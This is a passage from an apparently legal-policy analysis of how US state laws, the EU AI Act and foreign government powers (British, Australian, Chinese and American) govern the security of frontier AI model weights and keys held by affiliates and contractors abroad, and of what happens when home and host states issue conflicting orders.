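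If an American developer's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi trained a model, the subsidiary would itself be a frontier developer, and the group's revenue would make it a large one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that all three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. If so, they cover some foreign-trained models that the export rules probably no longer reach. A state attorney general would still need a way to collect a penalty from a company in Abu Dhabi.

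The meaning of "unreleased" is less clear because SB 53 does not define it. It could refer to weights the developer has not published, which would include nearly every closed model, or to the weights of a model the developer has not launched yet. On the second reading, the copies in Amazon Bedrock's deployment accounts, and most other copies that developers keep abroad to serve customers, would fall outside the clause as soon as customers could use the model. The wording allows either reading, but the first makes more sense as a security rule because a thief can do just as much with the weights of a launched model.

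SB 53 sets no minimum level of security either. The company describes its own practices, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not follow them. For the smallest company the law counts as large, that is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, because detailed published rules for a Singapore contractor are much easier for the Attorney General to enforce than a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

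The reporting rules leave out most thefts, because a developer must report unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, only if death or bodily injury results. If a contractor's employee steals a copy and sells it, the developer need not report the theft under that provision until somebody gets hurt. California protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, but it does not expressly extend this protection to a contractor's staff, who are the most likely to notice a problem at the contractor's site.

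New York's law is similar. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clause on weights and its limited use of "affiliate", but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Developers keep the right to argue that another person or entity was responsible for any harm. A parent could use this to blame a contractor that lost the weights, though it would not obviously excuse the parent for ignoring its own framework.

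Neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks, as the law firm Akerman points out. Illinois tries to supply one through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to have a framework from 1 January 2028 and to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of implementation by its employees and contractors. This is the only provision in the three laws that requires anyone to look at contractors.

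The audit may still miss a foreign site. The auditor has a right to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, which would include access logs and contracts, but the Act does not mention a right to enter premises. The auditor also measures the developer against the developer's own framework, so if that framework has no specific rules for foreign copies, the auditor has little to check them against.

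From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file disclosure statements in both Illinois and New York. These must include the developer's main owners and the addresses of its offices in the state, but need not include its foreign subsidiaries or the places where it stores weights. Both laws let the responsible agency ask for further information, so either state could require a confidential list of custodians without a new statute. This would be an easy improvement, because the agency needs to know about a site before it can supervise it.

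None of the three clauses on weights covers signing keys. The states do not require a developer to promise in its framework that it will protect code-signing keys, but a developer that makes that promise may have broken it if its build contractor leaks a key.

There are fewer duties at the federal level. When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. However, Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, including model weights, and to put them in its contracts. A developer can avoid these duties by not selling to the department.

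### The EU's security duty

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU is the home regulator for a French developer such as Mistral, but the Act also covers American developers that place such models on the EU market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

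The same overview explains that developers may show compliance by following a voluntary code or by other appropriate means. The security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to protect their models and infrastructure throughout the models' life. The duty ends only when the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. A closed model therefore stays covered after launch, which avoids the main ambiguity in the American laws. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

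The Code's most useful requirement for copies held abroad is a register, which ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* describes as a secure internal list of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored. Signatories must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they do not manage, limit data centre access to people who need it, and inspect those sites regularly for unauthorised people or equipment. A developer cannot do any of this for a Singapore data centre unless its contract with the operator allows it. So although the Code binds only the developer, it pushes the developer to obtain access and inspection rights from its contractors.

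Signatories to the Code define their own "Security Goal", meaning the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code does not name the host government. A developer that keeps weights in a country whose intelligence service might want them should arguably include that service, but the developer makes the first judgment about which attackers to expect.

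The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. It suggests providing access through an online interface, on site, on hardware that the developer supplies, or by publishing the weights. It does not list sending an evaluator a private copy of closed weights. An evaluator in another country can thus test a dangerous version of a model without getting a file it could keep.

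Before placing a model on the market, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report describing its security goal and measures, along with any available independent security reviews. It must update the report if a serious incident or near miss undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A theft of weights could meet that test without anyone being injured. The report does not have to include the register of locations, however, and the AI Office mostly starts from what the developer tells it. (Its powers to demand access to a model are a separate matter.)

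| Law | Security duty applies from | Position of affiliates and contractors | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No duty for merely holding weights | Attorney General can sue; no routine audit |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No duty for merely holding weights | State office receives filings; Attorney General can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | No duty for merely holding weights, but audits cover control of contractors | Annual independent audit; Attorney General can sue |
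| EU AI Act, with the Code | 2 August 2025 for new models; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Developer must protect the model and infrastructure wherever they are | AI Office; independent security reviews under the Code |

### Supervising a site the regulator cannot enter

Regulators enforcing a stricter law would face the same limit as BIS's investigators, who cannot simply enter a data centre in another country. How much this matters depends on which parts of a regulatory system need someone on site. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined how the United States enforces security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and included interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It concluded that an effective system needs security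 requirements, ways to verify compliance, means of enforcement, and an institution with enough authority, money and expertise to run it. If one of these is weak, compliance suffers and security gaps become more common.

RAND chose systems that apply mainly to organisations operating in the United States, where inspectors can usually enter the premises. The study is therefore good evidence about what a regulator needs at home, but it does not test whether the same methods work abroad, for example at a contractor's data centre in Singapore.

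Security requirements work reasonably well even when the weights are held abroad. The home state can require the parent to encrypt every copy, keep a register and store weights only at approved sites, and the parent can write these conditions into its contracts. Host law may prevent a contractor from complying with some of them, but the parent can then decide not to put the weights there.

Verification is much harder. The strictest system that Mitch and colleagues outline, which would need an act of Congress, includes audits, in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, whistleblower protection and government penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). The parent can write the quarterly reports at headquarters, but only from what the contractor tells it. An inspection in Singapore needs Singapore's consent. A penetration test over the internet needs no visit, but it could break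 Singaporean computer-crime law if the system's owner has not agreed to it.

Private auditors can fill part of this gap, because they can enter with the permission of whoever controls the building. The home state could require a parent to store weights only at sites whose operators have agreed to admit an auditor, though none of the three American states has done so. An auditor who visits once a year can check locks, logs and access lists but can't prove that nobody copied the weights between visits. The host state could also forbid the visit or restrict what the auditor takes out of the country.

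A home state can enforce duties much more effectively against the parent than at the foreign site. RAND's proposed penalties include corrective plans, rising fines, publicity and suspension of operations, and a home state can impose all of them on a company headquartered there. Suspending the parent's business would be a far stronger threat than the penalties of a few million dollars available under the state laws. The parent can then tell its subsidiary to shut a model down. But if a contractor refuses, or falsely claims to have deleted the weights, the home state cannot send officers abroad to seize the servers.

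Illinois has given the work to its emergency management agency, and New York has given it to a new office inside its financial regulator. The New York regulator already supervises branches of foreign banks, so it has experience with companies whose important decisions and records are in other countries. Either agency would still need technical staff and a way to work with regulators abroad. RAND suggests a new institute within the Commerce Department for its strictest system. That institute seems better suited to this task, since a federal body can more easily negotiate access with a foreign government.

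RAND's other options are weaker, but one of them may suit foreign sites. The federal government could buy AI only from developers that an outside assessor has approved, and withdraw approval if security lapses. Approval could require developers to give the assessor access to their foreign sites. The government would not need the power to enter a building in Singapore, because a developer that could not arrange access would lose the federal business. RAND rates the security this option would achieve as medium, partly because developers can opt out.

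### Criminal law abroad

Duties on the parent do little to deter an individual who wants to sell a copy. The main US criminal law for this is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. It punishes theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Unpublished weights should normally qualify as a trade secret if the developer has taken reasonable measures to protect them. (Developers can also bring civil suits.)

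Section 1837 of title 18 of the US Code extends the Act to conduct outside the United States if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation formed under US law, or if somebody commits an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States.

Suppose a German technician in Frankfurt copies an American developer's weights from a local server and sells them to a buyer in Berlin. The technician is not American, and neither is a German company such as A100 ROW GmbH. If no part of the scheme took place in the United States, section 1837 probably does not apply, even though the developer and its trade secret are American. The result changes if the technician downloads the weights from a server in Virginia, gets help from a colleague in California, or holds a US passport. Whether the Act covers a foreign affiliate's staff therefore depends little on who owns the affiliate.

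The case of Linwei Ding shows what prosecutors need in practice. Ding, a Chinese citizen, was an engineer at Google in California. From May 2022 he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. Prosecutors said he avoided detection by pasting material into Apple Notes and converting the notes to PDFs. He was also pursuing work with Chinese technology companies, including one he founded. In December 2023 he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight and arrested him in March. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

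Prosecutors hardly needed section 1837, because Ding copied the files in California. But they did need him to be in the United States when they came to arrest him, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States. If he had left a few weeks earlier, they would probably have been able to indict him but not try him. The timing also suggests that criminal law is a poor way to contain a leak. Ding had been copying files for well over a year before the search, and a thief could copy a set of weights in minutes.

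Extradition can fail between allies too. Germany's constitution allows German citizens to be extradited only to EU member states and international courts. If the Frankfurt technician had downloaded the weights from Virginia, American prosecutors could charge him but could not have him extradited from Germany. They would have to wait for him to travel or ask German prosecutors to bring a case under German law.

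## What can the host state force an affiliate to hand over?

The host state has a clear advantage over the home state because the building, the machines and the staff are on its territory. British or German police with a warrant can enter a data centre, and a local court can jail a manager who defies it. What the state gets depends on whether it demands a copy of the weights, a key, a signature made with a key, or a lasting technical capability for later use. Most countries regulate these demands through separate laws, nearly all of which deal with criminal evidence, intelligence work or private communications. The EU also has a power designed for AI models.

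### A copy of the weights

In the UK, police investigating a serious offence can ask a judge to order a company to produce confidential business material under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The company can contest the application, and ignoring the order is contempt of court. The material has to be useful to the investigation, so this power is poorly suited to a government that wants the model for other reasons.

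The intelligence agencies have a broader power. Under Part 5 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a Secretary of State can issue an equipment interference warrant, which lets an agency hack or otherwise interfere with equipment to obtain communications or any other information, which would include a model file on a server. The warrant must be necessary for national security, for preventing serious crime, or for economic well-being where that bears on national security. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. A telecommunications operator that receives the warrant must take the steps the agency asks for, if they are reasonably practicable. Revealing the warrant can carry up to five years in prison. A company can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for surveillance cases.

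The Act's definition of "telecommunications operator" extends beyond phone companies to services that help people create, manage or store communications over a network, so it almost certainly covers a cloud provider and probably covers a developer with a public chatbot. It might not cover a research subsidiary with no outside users. In that case, the agency could still use the warrant to copy the file, but it could not compel the subsidiary to help.

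As a host, the United States treats a foreign developer's files much like anyone else's. If a French developer keeps a model in Virginia, a federal grand jury can subpoena a copy from any company that controls one, and the company can ask a judge to quash the subpoena. For a search warrant, a judge must find probable cause that the file is evidence of a crime or played a part in one. Agents carry out the search before the company can object. A company that defies either order risks being held in contempt. A court can also forbid a cloud company from telling its customer about a demand for the customer's data.

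China's laws set fewer visible limits on what the state can demand. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret, and it lets intelligence agencies ask for whatever help they need. Anyone who obstructs them faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the conduct is criminal. Under the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, companies must cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations, and can be fined up to 500,000 yuan if they refuse. The law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which plainly includes weights. The agencies need internal approval, but neither law requires a judge's permission. A company can complain to the authorities about abuse, but this is a much weaker safeguard than an independent court.

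The leading American developers don't offer their own closed models in mainland China, so these laws mostly affect Chinese developers and any foreign developer whose contractor has staff there. EU member states have their own rules for criminal evidence. A German court can order the seizure of data from a Frankfurt data centre, and in an emergency a prosecutor can order it without waiting for the court. The affected company can ask a court to review the seizure.

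### A decryption key

If the copy is encrypted, the state will also want the decryption key. In the UK, it can demand the key under section 49 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, in the text current on 10 May 2026. The section applies once the police, an intelligence agency or another public authority has lawfully obtained encrypted data or is likely to. An official with the right permission, usually from a judge, can then serve a notice on anyone who appears to have the key. The demand must be proportionate, and there must be no other reasonable way to read the data. It must also be necessary for national security, crime prevention or the country's economic well-being, or for a public authority to perform its statutory functions.

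Section 49 covers any electronic data, not just communications, that nobody can readily read without a key. This includes encrypted weights. Suppose British officers lawfully seize a server in London and find an encrypted model on it. If the local company has both the file and the key, it may hand over the readable data and keep the key. This hardly helps an AI developer, because handing over the readable data means handing over the model. It does protect an email company, whose key might open thousands of other accounts.

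The later sections of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, in the text current on 10 July 2023, let officials insist on the key itself only in special circumstances. They must consider what else the key opens and how much the demand might harm the business. A developer that uses a separate key at each site therefore exposes less if it has to hand one over. But leaving the key in California may not protect the London copy, because under the Act an immediate right to obtain a key counts as possessing it. A subsidiary entitled to get the key from its parent on request may have to ask for it.

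If several people at a company have the key, the notice must normally go to a senior officer. Officials can serve it on a more junior employee if notifying a senior officer would defeat the purpose. Knowingly failing to comply carries up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. A company that deleted its key needs evidence of the deletion, because the court otherwise presumes that anyone who once had the key still has it. The notice can also require secrecy, and violating that requirement carries up to five years in prison.

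The secrecy rules give a person a defence if software designed to warn that a key is no longer secure gave the secret away and the person could not reasonably have stopped it. An alarm at the developer's headquarters might therefore lawfully go off when someone in London extracts a key. The defence would be weak if the London staff could easily have switched the alarm off, and it doesn't cover staff who phone headquarters themselves.

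Under section 49(9), a notice cannot require disclosure of a key that its owner intends to use only for making electronic signatures and that nobody has used for anything else. The exception makes sense because section 49 is meant to make data readable, and someone with a signing key could forge signatures. It should protect an ordinary code-signing key, like the one used to sign OpenAI's Mac applications. It would not protect a key that the developer has also used to decrypt files, even once.

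A key that signs the tokens a server checks before releasing decrypted weights is harder to classify. US export law may treat such a key like a password for the weights. Read literally, section 49(9) exempts it because it has only ever made signatures, but a British court could decide that its real purpose was to control access to data. No published decision appears to settle the point. The exemption applies only to section 49 notices, so an intelligence agency might still try to take a signing key from a server under an equipment interference warrant.

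In Australia, a magistrate can order a person to help investigators access data on a computer covered by a warrant, for instance by giving them a password. In serious cases, refusal carries up to ten years in prison. China's 2015 Counterterrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to provide decryption and other technical help in terrorism investigations.

The United States has no general law like section 49, and its best-known case did not decide whether a court can order a company to surrender its keys. In 2013, just after Edward Snowden leaked secrets from the National Security Agency, the FBI wanted to monitor his account at Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. A court ordered Lavabit to help record whom he was communicating with. Because the traffic was encrypted, the government obtained a warrant for the private key that protected the connections of all of Lavabit's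 roughly 400,000 users. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect Snowden's data himself, but prosecutors rejected this. Levison eventually supplied the key on paper, in type too small to use. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until he produced an electronic copy. Levison gave in after two days and closed the service.

An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because Levison had not properly raised his legal objections in the lower court. Lavabit shows that an American judge has ordered a company to disclose a key protecting all its users' data, and that daily fines can force a small company to comply quickly, but it doesn't establish that the surveillance laws authorised the order. The exception in section 49(9) would not have covered Lavabit's key, because the key protected the secrecy of connections as well as proving that the server belonged to Lavabit.

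### A signature

The state can sometimes order a company to use its signing key instead of handing it over. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system without the limits on guessing the passcode, then sign it so that the phone would accept it. The government said Apple could keep the software on its own premises and restrict it to that one phone.

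The court based its order on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple estimated the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It argued that the Act did not authorise forcing a company to do this work, that the burden was unreasonable, and that the order compelled it to speak, since software is a form of speech. In March the FBI said an outside party had found a way into the phone, and the government asked the court to withdraw the order. A magistrate in New York had refused a similar request in a separate case a few weeks earlier, but neither decision bound other courts.

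So no appeals court has ruled on whether the government can compel a company to write and sign software. The government had also raised a more drastic option in a footnote to one of its filings, citing Lavabit. If Apple objected to the labour of writing the program, it could hand over its source code and signing key, and the FBI would do the work. The government never pursued the idea, but the footnote suggests that American prosecutors do not regard signing keys as exempt, whereas section 49(9) does.

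For an AI developer, the equivalent might be an order to sign a modified release that records one customer's conversations. The state could also demand a signed token that makes a server release the decryption key for the weights. That would make the weights readable without anyone disclosing the signing key. How much a signature gives the state therefore depends on what machines do when they receive it.

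Section 49 of the British Act concerns disclosure, so it doesn't help the authorities obtain a signature. They could rely on an operator's duty to assist with an equipment interference warrant, which could arguably include signing an update that gives an agency access to a particular machine. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 comes closer to addressing signatures. It allows the head of the security service or of a police force to issue a technical assistance notice requiring a company to use abilities it already has. The listed forms of help include installing software, modifying a service and removing encryption the company has applied. The Act applies to almost any firm that provides an online service to users in Australia or supplies software for one.

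The Australian notice is secret, and disclosing it without authorisation can bring up to five years in prison. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 47,619 penalty units, which came to about A$10 million when the law passed and has risen since. The company can seek judicial review, but only of whether the notice is lawful. A notice cannot replace a warrant where the agency would otherwise need one.

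The Act's best-known safeguard bars any notice that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or authentication, meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. A notice may still target the technology that one particular person uses. A notice to sign a false update for a single suspect's device could therefore be lawful if it put nobody else at risk. Giving the police the developer's general release key would be much harder to justify. The safeguard could thus protect a developer's signing key but not its weights, because copying a model may not weaken any security system that other people rely on.

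### A lasting capability

Unlike the first three demands, which are for something that already exists when the order arrives, a technical capability notice requires a company to be ready to help with later warrants. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, in the text current on 10 August 2026, the Home Secretary can give one to a telecommunications operator anywhere in the world. The notice must be necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. It can require the operator to remove encryption that the operator has applied. The notice does not itself authorise anyone to take data, so the authorities still need a warrant or another authorisation each time they use the capability.

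Before serving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider whether compliance is technically feasible and what it would cost. Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, current on 13 August 2026, forbids the company and its staff from revealing the notice to "any other person" without permission. A parent company counts as another person, so if the Home Secretary served a notice on a London subsidiary alone, the subsidiary would need permission to tell its headquarters in California.

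A company that objects can ask the Home Secretary to review the notice, with advice from a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner. According to the Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, the company need not comply with the disputed part during the review. But it must not change the affected services in ways that would reduce its ability to help. A developer might therefore be unable to move its decryption keys out of Britain while it contests the notice. After the review, the company can take its case to the tribunal. Refusal carries no fixed fine, but the government can seek an injunction, and breaking that would be contempt of court. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements.

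Part 9 also provides for national security notices, which can be given only to telecommunications operators in the UK. A notice can require almost any step the Home Secretary considers necessary for national security, including helping an intelligence agency, but a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. Its main purpose cannot be something that needs a warrant. Anything the notice requires is lawful "for all purposes", so a London contractor would presumably have a defence in an English court if the developer sued it for breach of contract.

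Australia's Attorney-General can also issue technical capability notices, with the communications minister's approval. These can require a company to build a new capability, but not one that removes encryption, and the ban on systemic weaknesses applies. Before a notice takes effect, the company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired senior judge. The secrecy rules and fines are the same as for technical assistance notices.

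The UK used such a power in January 2025, when the government issued a notice to Apple. In February, Apple withdrew its Advanced Data Protection feature from British users. The feature keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* describes a tribunal document from August 2025 in which the notice's obligations applied to iCloud users worldwide. The tribunal was working from "assumed facts", which let it discuss the case without confirming anything secret, so the document does not prove what the notice contained.

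In August 2025, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times then reported that Britain had issued a second notice in September. Singh reports in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* that this notice applied only to users in Britain. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026 (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026).

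On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. The government had argued that even confirming that the notice existed would damage national security. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the tribunal normally has to accept the government's view on such questions unless it is irrational or legally flawed. In this case the judges tested the evidence, including newspaper reports that apparently came from government sources, and rejected the government's argument.

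That ruling did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal expects to hear the main case in the first half of 2027. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, an article in an online retailer's magazine, lists Apple's reported arguments, including that the government cannot order interception outside the UK and that the Act does not let it dictate which security features a company offers. The second argument matters more for AI developers, who might want to install hardware that prevents their own London staff from reading the weights. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government statement that the notice simply requires Apple to "maintain the ability" to help investigators. If the tribunal accepts that reasoning, a host state may have some power to stop a company from making compliance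 technically impossible.

### Do these powers reach a developer's own weights?

Interception laws fit weights poorly because a stored model isn't a message between users. The regulations under the British Act also describe the interception capabilities that a notice can demand in terms of communications and their attached data. A notice based on equipment interference would fit better, since warrants for it can obtain any kind of information. But under the Act, the government can enforce a capability notice against a company outside the UK only if the notice relates to interception or communications data. So the government could probably enforce a notice aimed at weights against a subsidiary in London but not against its parent in California. Setting up a British affiliate therefore exposes a developer to powers it would not face if it only served British customers.

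A developer's own data can also be customer data when it is stored in the cloud. If a French developer rents storage from an American cloud company, the developer is the customer, so a US warrant for stored customer content could cover its weights. The CLOUD Act can extend such a demand to copies that the cloud company controls abroad. It is less clear whether the same rules apply to Amazon Bedrock, where the deployment accounts belong to AWS. An ordinary subpoena or search warrant would not depend on whether those rules apply.

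Article 92 of the EU's AI Act explicitly lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check whether the developer is complying with the Act when documents alone don't show this, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. The Office can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, and officials must protect its trade secrets.

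The article does not mention weights. Its wording could justify letting an evaluator inspect or retrain a model on the developer's own servers if testing through the interface was not enough. Reading it to cover a copy for the Commission to keep would be a considerable stretch, because the Act provides for access for the purpose of evaluation. The request goes to the developer as the model's provider, wherever it is based, and not to a data centre operator in Frankfurt that merely stores the file.

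The British, Australian and American powers can also be used only for a recognised purpose, such as an investigation or national security. A government that wanted a competitor's model for its own industry would struggle to persuade a court that taking it was necessary and proportionate. National security is a broader ground. A government could argue that it needs a model to find flaws in its own infrastructure or to defend against attacks, and judges tend to defer to ministers on such questions. It is therefore hard to know how much the purpose test would protect a model from an intelligence agency.

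### What is on the public record

There appears to be no public case of a state compelling a developer, or a company storing its model, to hand over frontier weights. Lavabit surrendered a key to customers' traffic, Apple was ordered to produce signed software but never had to, and the British notice concerns access to iCloud data. The closest episode involved the developer's home state. In February 2026 the US Defense Department reportedly threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The dispute was over the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models, not custody of the weights.

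One likely reason for the lack of cases is that governments rarely need the weights themselves. They can buy access to most models, and developers often voluntarily let official evaluators test new ones. A host state would have more reason to demand weights if a developer withdrew its service or if the home state forbade the developer to sell it. Neither has been common so far.

The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because many of these orders are secret. In February 2026, Britain's information regulator, the ICO, upheld the government's refusal to say whether it held information about the Apple notice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Official confirmation came nine months later, some 21 months after the first press reports, and required leaks and litigation by one of the world's richest companies. A small contractor with a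 copy of a model would be much less likely to bring such a case.

The secrecy can also limit what the home state learns about an order. According to a letter from two members of the US Congress to the tribunal, Britain let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but did not let it discuss the matter in further detail with Congress. If a host state handled an order for weights the same way, the home state would learn only what the host state let the company reveal.

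The table sets out the main powers. British entries reflect the texts dated above.

| Host state and power | What it can require | Who issues it | Secrecy | Challenge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: equipment interference warrant | A copy; help from a telecommunications operator | Secretary of State for the intelligence agencies, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval | Yes | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Injunction for refusing to help; up to 5 years for disclosure |
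| UK: section 49 notice | Readable data or a decryption key, but not a signature-only key | Authorised official, usually with a judge's permission | If the notice requires it | Defences at trial; tribunal in some cases | Up to 2 years, or 5 for national security |
| UK: technical capability notice | A lasting ability to help with warrants | Home Secretary, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval | Yes | Government review; tribunal | Injunction, then contempt |
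| Australia: technical assistance notice | Existing abilities, possibly including a signature | Head of the security service or a police force | Yes | Judicial review | Up to 47,619 penalty units for a company |
| Australia: technical capability notice | A new capability, but no systemic weakness | Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Yes | Expert assessment; judicial review | Up to 47,619 penalty units for a company |
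| China: National Intelligence Law and Data Security Law | Data and broad assistance, probably including keys and signatures | Intelligence, state security and police agencies | Yes, for intelligence work | Complaint to the authorities | Up to 15 days' detention or 500,000 yuan; possible prosecution |
| EU: AI Act, Article 92 | Access to a model for evaluation | European Commission, through the AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | Court of Justice | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
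| United States: subpoena or search warrant | A copy; a key was obtained from Lavabit, but its legality was not settled | Grand jury for a subpoena; judge for a warrant | Sometimes | Motion to quash, or a challenge after the search | Contempt |
| United States: All Writs Act order | Technical help; compelled signing is unresolved | Federal court | Sometimes | Objection and appeal | Contempt |

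## Which order prevails when home and host states conflict?

A company that obeys a host state's order may break its home state's law. No international court or general treaty decides which order prevails. Each state's courts apply their own law, so a company can face two valid but contradictory orders, with penalties for disobeying either.

International law recognises territory and nationality as the two main grounds on which a state can regulate a company. Britain can make rules for any server, employee or business in Britain, and the United States can make rules for American companies and citizens wherever they are. A London subsidiary usually counts as British, because a company's nationality normally depends on where it was incorporated. If the United States regulates that subsidiary because its parent is American or its weights came from America, other states are much less willing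 to accept its authority to do so.

A state's power to make rules extends further than its power to enforce them. As privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025) points out, French police would probably arrest Canadian officers who arrived in Paris with an Ontario search warrant. A production order avoids this problem because it requires a company to retrieve the data itself. The data can be stored anywhere, as long as the court has jurisdiction over the company and the company controls the data.

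### Possession, custody or control

In American civil cases, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure can require a company to produce documents and electronic files in its "possession, custody, or control". Courts use much the same test for grand jury subpoenas. Most disputes are about control, and courts disagree about what it means.

Under the legal-right version, a company controls a file if it has a legal right to obtain it on demand. The federal appeals court for California adopted this version in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999). Under the practical-ability version, which federal courts in New York use, a company controls a file if it can get it in practice. Suppose a contractor in Singapore has always sent a developer any file the developer requested, though the contract doesn't require this. A New York court could find that the developer controls those files, while a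 California court probably would not.

Both versions normally cover the files of a wholly owned subsidiary, since the parent can appoint and instruct its directors. A joint venture is a harder case because the developer may need its partner's agreement.

Courts are less likely to find that a subsidiary controls its parent's files, because a subsidiary has no right to instruct its parent. But in *Cooper Industries v. British Aerospace* (1984), a New York court ordered an American subsidiary that serviced its British parent's aircraft to produce the parent's manuals, because the subsidiary needed them for its ordinary work. By the same reasoning, a French developer's New York office might have to produce weights stored in Paris if its engineers routinely download them.

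A US court rarely needs an American developer's foreign copy of a model, because the developer has the original. The control test is more useful to the home state for records that exist only abroad, such as a contractor's log of who opened the model file.

### When foreign law forbids disclosure

*Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958) began with assets that the US government had seized during the Second World War as German property. A Swiss holding company sued to recover them, and the government asked for records from the company's Swiss bank. Producing them would have been a crime in Switzerland. Two weeks before the deadline, the Swiss Federal Attorney "confiscated" the records, although nobody physically took them away, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Societe Internationale, Etc. v. McGranery* (1953).

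The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company still controlled the records despite Swiss law, because otherwise owners of seized assets could use any country's strict secrecy rules to avoid disclosure. But the Court reversed the dismissal of the company's lawsuit because the company had worked hard to comply and had secured the release of more than 190,000 documents. It called fear of prosecution a "weighty excuse" for not producing the rest. The Court also said it would matter if the government could prove its claim that the company had deliberately taken advantage of Swiss secrecy. A developer that stored access logs in a secrecy jurisdiction to keep them from American courts would therefore be in a weaker position.

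Later courts were less sympathetic to banks that resisted criminal investigations. In *United States v. First Nat. City Bank* (1968), the Second Circuit upheld a fine of $2,000 a day against a New York bank that withheld its Frankfurt branch's records, and a 60-day jail sentence for one of its officers. German law exposed the bank only to a civil claim, which the judge thought it could probably defeat.

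Bahamian law punished breaches of bank secrecy with up to two years in prison. In *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings* (1982), the Eleventh Circuit still upheld a contempt ruling against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami, for withholding records held in the Bahamas. The bank wanted prosecutors to ask a Bahamian court for the records, but the judges refused to require this because it would take time and money and might fail.

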